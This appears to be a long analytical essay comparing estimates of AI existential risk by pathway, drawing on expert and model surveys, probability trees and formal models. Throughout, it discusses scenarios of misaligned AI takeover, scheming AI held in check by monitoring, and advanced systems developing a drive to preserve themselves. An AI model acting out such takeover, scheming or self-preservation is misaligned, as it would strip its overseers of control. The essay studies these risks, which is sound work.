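Critch wants companies that make money from living, healthy people to grow rich from AI early and then lobby for laws that protect their customers, which they have a commercial interest in doing. He also supports rules that require human involvement in industry, and social movements that celebrate being human. But he thinks products can change the world more than arguments, and he points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 did more to make people take AGI seriously than all the earlier policy reports.

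Critch favours healthcare as the candidate because it does good even if the larger plan fails. Developers also have to work out what it means for AI to look after someone while respecting their consent. A lead in healthcare is unlikely to alarm a rival country, whereas a sudden lead in education or entertainment might look like a propaganda weapon. Critch has a stake in this argument because he co-founded Healthcare Agents, a company that uses AI to gather patients' records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

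Several readers thought the plan would fail because machines can expand so much faster than anything that serves human bodies. Suppose the human economy starts at 40% of output and grows by 5% a year, while the machine economy grows by 20%. After twenty years, people would have more than two and a half times as much healthcare and other services as before, but the industries providing them would have shrunk to about 4% of the economy. Those industries would be lobbying against a machine economy more than twenty times their size. When a reader asked how people could keep control of regulation without economic, political or military power, Critch said he had no model for that. People have to keep some of the power they already have, and he gives them about a 15% chance of doing so.

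Healthcare companies would also be unreliable allies. They depend on patients or governments that can pay, so they would weaken as people lost their incomes. A hospital chain could lower its costs by letting machines make its decisions and by buying from the production web. The hope of new medicines is also one of the main reasons people give for developing AI faster. Critch's companies may well help many patients, but mining firms would still have the same reasons to automate.

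Rules that apply to every firm look more promising. One reader suggested extending the laws that reserve certain tasks for qualified doctors, lawyers and auditors, so that a licensed human would have to stay in charge of key industrial processes. The reader admitted that this would slow growth, which would give other countries a reason not to adopt it. Like other oversight rules, it could also become a formality. But within a country that adopted it, the requirement would apply to mining firms as well as hospitals.

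## Surveys that ask researchers which pathway is likelier

Critch's ranking is one person's judgement. The most direct attempt to collect many such judgements is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was, with a sixth option for everything else.

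| Scenario | What goes wrong | Closest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misaligned AI |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people lose all of theirs | Misaligned AI |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, as in part 1 of Christiano's 2019 essay | Gradual disempowerment |
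| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans | Dangerous technology, in part |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Dangerous technology, in part |

The medians for the five named scenarios were almost level, at 10% to 12.5%. "Other" got 20%.

Despite this near-tie, most of the researchers thought some scenarios were likelier than others. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Individual estimates were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 if they had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different cause. The respondents' confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

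The popularity of "other" suggests that any short list of pathways leaves out scenarios researchers take seriously. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up.

### Why the medians don't add up to 100%

The six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 83%. Nobody made an arithmetic mistake. A median is the middle answer to one question, and the person in the middle may be different each time. Three imaginary respondents show how far this can go:

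| Respondent | Takeover | Collapse | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 30%. Means also add up to 100% if everyone answers every part. In the 2020 survey, the means were 15% to 18% for each of the five named scenarios and 25% for "other", for a total between 100% and 115%. Any excess over 100% is probably because Clarke and colleagues told people to skip scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour, so a slightly different group answered each part.

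The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which involve misaligned systems. This exceeds the sum of the three medians because the organisers added up each person's answers before taking the median. The 50% includes the easy-to-measure goals scenario, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover. Using means, the two takeover scenarios together get 30% to 36%, and so do war and misuse combined.

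The 50% may also partly reflect how the questionnaire divided up the scenarios. Three of the six options involved misaligned systems, so a respondent with no idea who split the total evenly would have given them half. An even split would put each option at 16.7%, and the means for the named scenarios are all within two points of that. People who divide a total among listed options tend to favour equal shares, so a questionnaire with two kinds of war and only one misaligned AI option might have led to a different pathway coming first. Most respondents clearly didn't split their answers evenly, so this can't fully explain the result, but it makes the survey weak evidence about which pathway is largest.

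Who is surveyed may matter as much as which options they are given. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the unpublished full paper, people in policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technology were more concerned about misaligned systems. The difference was about 10% versus 15%. Since the medians were within 2.5 points of one another, inviting a different mix of people could have changed the order.

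### Turning shares into probabilities

The survey also asked for the overall chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Multiplying the mean by the 50% share for misaligned systems would give about a 12% chance of catastrophe from that cause, but this is valid only if optimists and pessimists divide the risk among causes in the same way.

Multiplying a survey's average P(doom) by the average share attributed to misalignment can give the wrong average probability of catastrophe from misalignment. For example, a pessimist might put AI catastrophe at 90% and attribute nine tenths of it to misalignment, while an optimist puts it at 2% and attributes a tenth to misalignment. Their average P(doom) is 46% and their average share is 50%, which multiply to 23%. But the pessimist gives misalignment 81% and the optimist gives it 0.2%, so the average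 is about 41%. Multiplying each person's own figures before averaging avoids this error, but it requires the individual answers, and Clarke and colleagues published only a summary.

Astral Codex Ten misread their 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction. The question also covered war, misuse and futures in which people survive but fall permanently short of their potential.

Combining figures from different surveys is even riskier. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked 44 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. The discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. That median, for only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, is three times the 2020 survey's median for all of them together.

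Some of the gap came from who answered. MIRI staff made up about 19% of those who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the 2020 survey, and their average answer was 80%. But without MIRI staff and the people who gave no affiliation, the median was still 26%. Bensinger suggested that the answer format also mattered. The 2020 survey offered a list of percentages, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. His own survey just asked for a number. If someone compared the misalignment figure from his survey with the misuse figure from the other, the difference would mostly reflect how the two surveys were conducted.

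### Where people would put more resources

In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about risk and priorities. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question didn't limit the cause to AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One didn't count futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

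The organisers asked which dangers should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), but didn't ask for a probability for each cause. Human takeover with the help of AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more resources. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Nearly all of that slight lean towards fewer resources came from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

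This doesn't mean the attendees thought human takeover was more likely. Someone could consider misaligned takeover four times as likely and still want to move money away from that risk if fifty times as many people already worked on it. An organiser of the 2020 survey drew the same distinction in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, explaining that the questions were about what had gone wrong, not what people should do about it. When a reader tried to turn the results into a ranking of research fields, Clarke objected that one kind of work can reduce several risks. For example, better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

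Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, thought the summit's results partly reflected who was invited. He argued that the organisers had chosen people who already shared a certain outlook, and that prominent members of that group had written widely read memos in favour of working on human takeover. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also found the resources question confusing, because some people might have rated which areas should grow, while others might have divided a fixed budget, which would require giving something a negative score.

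One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for people with a particular outlook but thought Kulveit overstated the influence of the memos. The memo platform soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This reply addresses the concern about the memos better than the concern about who attended. Kulveit's point about the wording also matters a good deal because the result, −0.14, is so small.

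The survey exposes a gap in the three-way split. A permanent takeover by humans using obedient AI, which would fall under Christiano's "other failures", doesn't fit any of the three pathways well.

### Panels that rate causes separately

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put a longer list to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about. For each, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, both with no new safeguards and with practical, cost-effective ones. The averages for some of the most relevant risks were:

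| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | about 17% | 7% |

Weapons rank slightly above misaligned AI, but the 95% confidence interval for weapons alone runs from 15% to 27.5%. The top row can't be assigned to any one pathway, because its definition includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was listed but was not among the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues note that their harm thresholds may have been easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, which would put loss of human agency at a disadvantage.

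These figures don't add up to a P(doom), for two reasons. First, the bar for catastrophe is low. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify, and $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Second, the risks can overlap. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all occurred together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

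Forecasting panels ask about more severe outcomes but divide the causes less finely. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament that produced the pandemic forecasts, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes together, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Saeri and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 3% from the same tournament for extinction caused by AI.

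In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the fast scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. In the slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median chance from AI was 2%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, rather than dividing the medians, and the median share was 67% in the fast scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

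The institute didn't ask how AI's share divides among takeover, weapons and other causes. Some panellists doubted that causes could be separated, since they expected AI to play a part in almost any future catastrophe. The panel discussed causes for a much smaller event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. Its members most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and less often expected deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These answers are weak evidence about extinction, because the most common kind of accident is rarely the kind that could kill everyone.

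A recent survey did ask for the main cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but its respondents were language models rather than researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, surveyed 241 models in November. Their median estimate of the probability was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same probability question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The main cause given was loss of control over AI in 88% of the models' answers, competitive races in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

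The 88% measures how often the models chose loss of control, not how much of the risk they attributed to it. A model that gave loss of control 40%, races 35% and misuse 25% would choose loss of control every time. The models' agreement is also poor evidence, since they were trained on much of the same writing, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how developers train the models. If so, the result mainly shows that people have written more about loss of control than about the alternatives.

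### A general factor of doom

All these surveys rely on people having separate opinions about separate dangers, but Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that many don't. In a survey he had read, climate experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to prevent it were more opposed than their colleagues to deliberately cooling the planet. He would have expected them to be keener on a backup plan. He guessed that each expert had a general sense of how bad things were and answered every question to match.

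He thought AI safety researchers might do the same, and listed nine questions that could be used to check. They include how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach values to a machine, whether two similar ethical systems are similarly good, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. Some of the answers should be correlated. But if each question has one hopeful and one gloomy answer, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and it would be strange if most people were hopeful on all nine or gloomy on all nine. If they were, splitting P(doom) would tell us very little, because someone who felt that doom was 46% likely would just be dividing that overall feeling among the pathways.

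There is little evidence so far. Heninger compared answers to three pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and found no correlation. He couldn't tell whether the respondents had detailed views or no real view at all, and they weren't the safety researchers he had in mind.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the views of 111 AI experts formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. This looks like a general factor, but the beliefs in each cluster also support one another. For example, if machines have no goals, turning them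 off should be easy. One belief, that some AI systems may deserve moral concern, had little connection with the others, so the experts' answers didn't all reflect one general attitude.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 15% of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, including about ten safety researchers.

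The 2020 survey doesn't settle the question either. When Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also favoured another, Clarke reported only weak correlations. But respondents were dividing a fixed total, so anyone who gave more to one scenario had to give less to the others. With six equally variable shares, that constraint makes the average correlation −0.2. The shares also don't show a respondent's general pessimism, which affects the overall probability they give to catastrophe.

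A better test would ask for the chance of each pathway in turn, assuming that the earlier ones hadn't happened. Respondents could then give high estimates for every pathway, or low estimates for every pathway. They might have a good reason to do so, such as a low opinion of governments, so the survey would also need questions about dangers unrelated to AI or politics. Heninger suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. If people's estimates for a giant volcanic eruption predicted their estimates for gradual disempowerment, the most likely explanation would be temperament.

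## Probability trees and formal models

Surveys can collect estimates for separate dangers without specifying how to combine them. A formal model needs an exact rule for combining them, and the choice of rule affects which dangers the total includes. Three recent models treat the three pathways very differently.

### The AI Safety Camp tree

Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, present an interactive tree that they built at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept, so they based it on a rule of probability that holds whatever one believes:

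P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

E is the event the user worries about, such as extinction within 30 years. A is the set of worlds in which AI makes E more likely, and P(E|A) is the probability of E in those worlds.

The tree divides the AI-driven worlds by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system or from many. If it comes from one, the tree then splits on whether that system has an internal model of the danger. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusts to order retaliation would have no such model. If the system has one, the last split is whether it predicts the catastrophe or causes it by mistake.

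The team hadn't thought much about well-aligned AI making a terrible mistake until they drew this last branch, when they decided it was significantly more likely than they had assumed. They compare people who dismiss this risk to a chimpanzee who thinks animals smart enough to reach the Moon would never be dumb enough to change their own planet's climate. Such a mistake doesn't fit the three pathways well, because the AI has the intended goals, nobody is misusing it, and the disaster could be sudden.

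Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance to AI-driven worlds. She splits them evenly between worlds where the danger comes from a single AI, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and worlds where it comes from many, with a 10% risk. She gives all other worlds a 2% risk. Her total is 20.4%:

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.204

The single-AI branch contributes 16 percentage points, the many-AI branch 4 and the other worlds 0.4.

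### Sensitivity and cruxes

The website's sensitivity analysis calculates the derivative of the total with respect to each input, which is how much the total changes when that input rises by one point. The many-AI branch contains 40% of Ann's worlds, so the derivative for its risk is 0.4, and raising that risk from 10% to 15% adds 2 points to her total.

| Input | Ann's value | Effect of adding 5 points |
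|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-driven world | 80% | +1.15 |
| Share of those worlds with a single dangerous AI | 50% | +1.2 |
| Risk from a single AI | 40% | +2 |
| Risk from many AIs | 10% | +2 |
| Risk in other worlds | 2% | +1 |

The two risks from AI have the same derivative, but Ann may be much less sure of one than the other. If the single-AI risk could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, her total could move by 8 points in either direction. If the many-AI risk could be from 5% to 15%, her total could move by only 2 points. In that case, she would learn more by studying the single-AI risk.

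The website can also combine such ranges. Using the extremes of both ranges gives Ann a total between 10.4% and 30.4%. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend treating the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles and drawing values independently, which gives roughly 12% to 29%. This range is probably too narrow, because someone who underestimates the danger from one AI is likely to underestimate the danger from many.

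Crux analysis is a way to find the inputs that explain why two people disagree. In the team's example, person A puts the many-AI risk at 10% and person B puts it at 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would rise by 2.2 percentage points, and if B adopted A's, B's total would fall by 2.4. The effects differ because A gives that branch an overall probability of 44% and B gives it 48%.

Agreeing about one input can make two people disagree more overall. Suppose Ben shares Ann's other figures but puts the single-AI risk at 10% and the many-AI risk at 20%. His total is 12.4%, 8 percentage points below hers. If Ann adopts his many-AI figure, her total rises to 24.4% and the gap grows to 12 points. If she adopts only his single-AI figure, her total falls to 8.4%, below his.

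The website includes ready-made worldviews for prominent figures, but an AI inferred them from public statements and the figures haven't endorsed them. Comparing two of these worldviews may therefore not show where the people themselves disagree.

### What the branches leave out

None of the three pathways has a branch of its own. The single-AI branch includes both a superintelligence that seizes power and a country that uses the leading AI system to make new weapons. The many-AI branch includes Critch's production web, rival misaligned systems that push people aside, and an arms race between countries that fear each other's AI. We therefore can't infer from Ann's 16 and 4 points how she would rank the pathways.

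Several readers thought the tree included the wrong questions. One considered it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and wanted questions about takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it), whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the danger seriously. Another cared most about a treaty banning dangerous development and about how hard alignment is. A defender of the tree replied that any shared structure will have parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential. The defender also pointed out that users can choose the number of years. That choice doesn't settle takeoff speed, because two people can both consider the next 30 years and disagree about whether the crucial step will take a week or a decade.

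Leaving out takeoff speed doesn't make Ann's total wrong, because her estimates can be averages over fast and slow takeoffs. But it can hide what matters most. Suppose she thinks the two speeds are equally likely and that a fast takeoff would usually leave one AI system far ahead of the rest. The figures below average out to her original answers:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
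| Share of AI-driven worlds with a single dangerous AI | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk from a single AI | 45% | 20% | 40% |
| Risk from many AIs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Points from a single AI | 28.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Points from many AIs | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Total, including other worlds | 30.8% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

The 40% is a weighted average, because most single-AI worlds have a fast takeoff. Learning the takeoff speed would move her total by more than 10 points either way and could reverse the order of the two branches. But takeoff speed isn't an input, so it can't appear in the sensitivity analysis as something worth investigating.

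Other trees include some of the missing questions. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* has branches for whether people solve technical alignment, whether AI takes over, and whether a disaster is so large that technology hasn't recovered a century later. The last branch is close to the second pathway, but it also includes collapses that last more than a century but aren't permanent. The paper defines takeover as AI controlling the planet's resources with people unable to regain control. This covers both slow and sudden losses of control, so it combines the first and third pathways.

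One reader's results from *Map of AI futures*, an earlier interactive flowchart, show how much the choice of questions can matter. The chart gave an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, with the rest ambiguous, while the reader's own estimates were 10% for extinction and 88% for utopia. Comparing only the extinction figures, which almost match, would miss this disagreement. The reader suspected that the chart lacked some important paths or framed them differently from how they saw the world.

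A member of the AI Safety Camp project had a different complaint. In *are we locked into p doom*, they object that an early version of the tree concentrated on what AI can do and treated society's vulnerability as an afterthought. Their alternative is

P(doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(lock-in)

Here M means that dangerous conditions in the world can change, C means that AI can change them, and lock-in means that things get worse faster than people can correct them. The formula applies equally to a misaligned superintelligence, a misused system or thousands of interacting bots, so it doesn't divide P(doom) among the pathways.

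It does draw attention to people's ability to correct mistakes, which matters on every pathway. But M and C are both close to certain. If each is 98% and lock-in is 30%, the total is 28.8%, and almost all the uncertainty is about lock-in. The definition of lock-in is also too weak for P(doom), because a problem can grow faster than people respond to it for a while and then come under control, as an epidemic may once a vaccine arrives.

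### Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities

The economists Growiec and Prettner published their breakdown of P(doom) in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026. It has four inputs:

- p1 is the chance that transformative AI, which can outperform people at all economically valuable work, arrives within a chosen period.
- p2 is the chance that such AI takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
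- p3 is the chance that an AI that takes over has goals that conflict with long-run human flourishing.
- p4 is the chance that an AI with good goals at the time of takeover isn't corrigible, meaning that it won't correct those goals as circumstances change or keep them sound as it improves itself.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from a later failure to correct goals that were once good:

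P(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

With values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first term is 12% and the second is 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. Removing the initial misalignment would lower the total to 8%, not 5.6%, because the AI systems that would otherwise have started misaligned could still go wrong later.

| Outcome | Probability | Counts as doom |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 20% | No |
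| Transformative AI without a takeover | 40% | No |
| Takeover by AI that stays aligned | 22.4% | No |
| Takeover by AI misaligned from the start | 12% | Yes |
| Takeover by AI that is aligned at first but not corrigible | 5.6% | Yes |

Growiec and Prettner assume that AI creates no existential risk without a takeover. This sets the risk to zero in 60% of the worlds in the example, including any in which terrorists use obedient AI to make a pathogen or people slowly lose influence while keeping the formal power to intervene. Societal collapse from dangerous technology and gradual disempowerment therefore can't cause doom on their own in the model, so their small contribution to the total isn't evidence that they are unlikely.

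Allowing for them takes one more term. Let r be the chance that transformative AI leads to an existential catastrophe without a takeover:

p1 × (1 − p2) × r

If r is 15%, this adds 6 percentage points and brings the total to 23.6%. Preventing takeover, by setting p2 to zero, removes all the risk in the original model but leaves 12% with the extra term, because all the worlds with transformative AI then face the 15% risk.

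The other two pathways do appear in the model after a takeover. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI whose goals were good at first but which doesn't adjust them as the side effects of economic growth build up. Those effects could include nuclear war, a lethal bioweapon, pollution, or people's loss of agency and purpose. In one version, the annual hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to the hazard each year. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.03 percentage points a year, it is only 0.3% after a decade, but the chance of surviving for a century is about 22%:

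e^(−0.0003 × 100² / 2) ≈ 0.22

This is a useful way to describe a danger that builds up slowly, but it would make more sense without the requirement that AI has already taken over.

The model also treats some losses of human control as success. In the 22.4% of worlds where an aligned and corrigible AI takes over, people can't interfere with its decisions but enjoy enormous economic growth. Growiec and Prettner think growth on that scale requires a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. Carlsmith gave only a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would turn out well, though he was considering AI that had seized power against its designers' intentions. Someone who accepts all four of the model's inputs but counts every permanent loss of control as a catastrophe would add the 22.4% and get 40%.

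Many combinations of inputs produce similar totals. Setting all four to 50% gives about 19%. Assuming that transformative AI is certain, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance of failing to stay aligned, gives 19.5%. The first set includes a 50% chance that transformative AI does not arrive in the period, while the second has a 70% chance that it arrives and people stay in charge. Growiec and Prettner also chose inputs to match several famous people's totals, but they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people.

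### Catastrophes and quieter endings

Sienicki and Sienicki write their sum of existential outcomes with and without a civilisation-scale catastrophe as a formula. C is the catastrophe, E is any of their three permanent end states, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

They don't estimate any of these probabilities. For illustration, suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding every permanent end state if it does. The first term is then 20% × 30% = 6%. If another 10% of worlds reach a permanent end state without the catastrophe, the total is 16%.

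The second term includes gradual disempowerment, which Growiec and Prettner leave out unless AI has already taken over, but the two groups of outcomes still don't match the three pathways. A misaligned AI that took control without much violence would also belong in the second group. If a pandemic led a government to give AI systems emergency powers that people never regained, the result would belong in the first group, although it might look exactly like gradual disempowerment.

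The first group can include outcomes that the catastrophe didn't cause. Suppose the world recovers from an AI-designed pandemic in 2035 and then, for unrelated reasons, loses control to machines in 2080. Both events happen, so the formula counts this world in the first group. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that calling an outcome the result of a catastrophe requires a separate argument about causes.

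The two groups are disjoint because every world either includes the catastrophe or doesn't. They can still share causes. Competition between AI companies, for example, might weaken the safeguards against a sudden disaster and also push firms to hand over decisions to machines. Suppose intense competition and careful development are equally likely:

| | Intense competition | Careful development | Average |
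|---|---|---|---|
| Existential outcome with the catastrophe | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Existential outcome without it | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Total | 28% | 4% | 16% |

A policy that guaranteed careful development would lower the first figure from 6% to 2%. It would also lower the other figure from 10% to 2%, so the total would fall from 16% to 4%, rather than to the 12% expected if the other figure stayed the same. Adding the probabilities of disjoint groups is correct, but an action that changes one probability may also change the other.

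The chance of recovery can also be misleading on its own, because it can fall even when existential risk falls. Suppose the 20% chance of catastrophe is split evenly between milder disasters, a tenth of which lead to a permanent end state, and severe ones, half of which do. If governments prevented all the milder disasters, the existential risk from catastrophes would fall from 6% to 5%. The chance of avoiding a permanent end state after a catastrophe would also fall, from 70% to 50%, because only severe catastrophes would remain.

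## Which pathway is largest, and whether aligned AI would remove the others

Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for each of the three pathways, so the table shows the closest attempts. The last two rows come from a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and from a comment in an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper.

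| Who | Event | Deadline | Misaligned AI | Dangerous technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | No figure | No figure |
| Christiano | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Ten years after powerful AI | 22% | 9%, only if most people die | No separate figure (15% for all other failures) |
| Reader who replied to Christiano | Doom, with 33% set aside as unknowable | None | 24% | 7% | No figure |
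| Critch | Extinction | 2050 | 35% | No figure | 50% |
| Reviewer | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Near future" for the 8%, none for the 2.6% | 2.6% | No separate figure (about 8% for all other AI causes) | Part of the same 8% |
| Commenter | Takeover, or extreme loss of influence | None | 10% after precautions | No figure | About 40%, including concentrated power |

Duvenaud's 70% to 80% isn't in the table because he didn't divide it.

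An empty cell doesn't mean zero, and it can't be filled with a figure from another row. Critch's two dangers add up to 85%, and he gives humanity the remaining 15% as its chance of survival. He must therefore either think extinction by terrorists or engineered pathogens is very unlikely or count it under one of the other headings. Adding Christiano's 9% would cut the chance of survival to 6%, which isn't what Critch believes.

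Comparing figures within a row is safer. Christiano gives misaligned AI the highest probability, while Critch and the commenter give slow loss of control the highest. The reviewer gives the other causes combined three times the probability of misaligned AI, but those causes include two pathways and anything else people might do with AI, so misaligned AI could still be the largest single cause.

### Where the two new estimates come from

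The reviewer's 2.6% is a product of five steps. There is a 90% chance that people build superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, and a 30% chance that researchers then fail to fix the problem. The fourth step is that no smaller AI disaster frightens governments into a ban. The reviewer calls such a warning "around coinflip odds", but the total works out only if it has about a 60% chance of stopping development, which leaves 40%. Finally, there is an 80% chance that the AI is able to defeat humanity:

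0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Most of the disagreement with MIRI is about the second step, whether ordinary training works. The reviewer compares training to rewarding and shocking a rat, and points out that current models are mostly friendly. MIRI would reply that friendliness in a system without power is weak evidence. If the reviewer accepted this and lowered the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 10%, the estimated risk from misaligned AI would rise to 7.8%, about equal to the risk from all other causes combined. A reader also objected that errors in the five steps would be correlated, the same problem Carlsmith had with his six steps.

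The commenter put the chance of scheming AI at 20%, and the chance of an actual takeover at 10% after precautions such as close monitoring. The 40% covers three quite different outcomes: gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. A dictator with obedient AI has concentrated power without any gradual loss of human control, and some countries have lost democracy and regained it. If only a quarter of the 40% were for outcomes that are both gradual and permanent, they would be as likely as takeover.

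### Would a fast takeover come first?

People who worry mostly about misalignment often argue that it would cause a catastrophe first. If superintelligence is two years away, a takeover could happen before terrorists learn to use the technology or firms finish replacing their managers with AI.

The premise looks stronger than it did a year ago. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

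The main evidence Lifland and colleagues use is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations now put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The full model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

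The underlying estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it published quickly and warned of possible errors. Still, several methods give similar dates, and it would be unwise to plan on having decades.

But a date doesn't show how likely a takeover is. Lifland and colleagues separately claim that companies are not on track to align such a system. Somebody who accepts the dates but rejects that claim has little reason to change their mind about takeover. If the reviewer became certain that superintelligence was coming, the 2.6% would rise only to 2.9%.

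Coming first also isn't the same as being largest. Suppose AI has a single 20% chance of taking over when it reaches a certain level, and dangerous technology brings a 1% chance of permanent collapse every year for a century, before and after that moment:

| Outcome within a century | AI reaches that level in year 2 | AI reaches that level in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse before then | 2% | 18% |
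| Takeover | 20% | 16% |
| Collapse afterwards | 49% | 36% |
| Neither | 29% | 29% |

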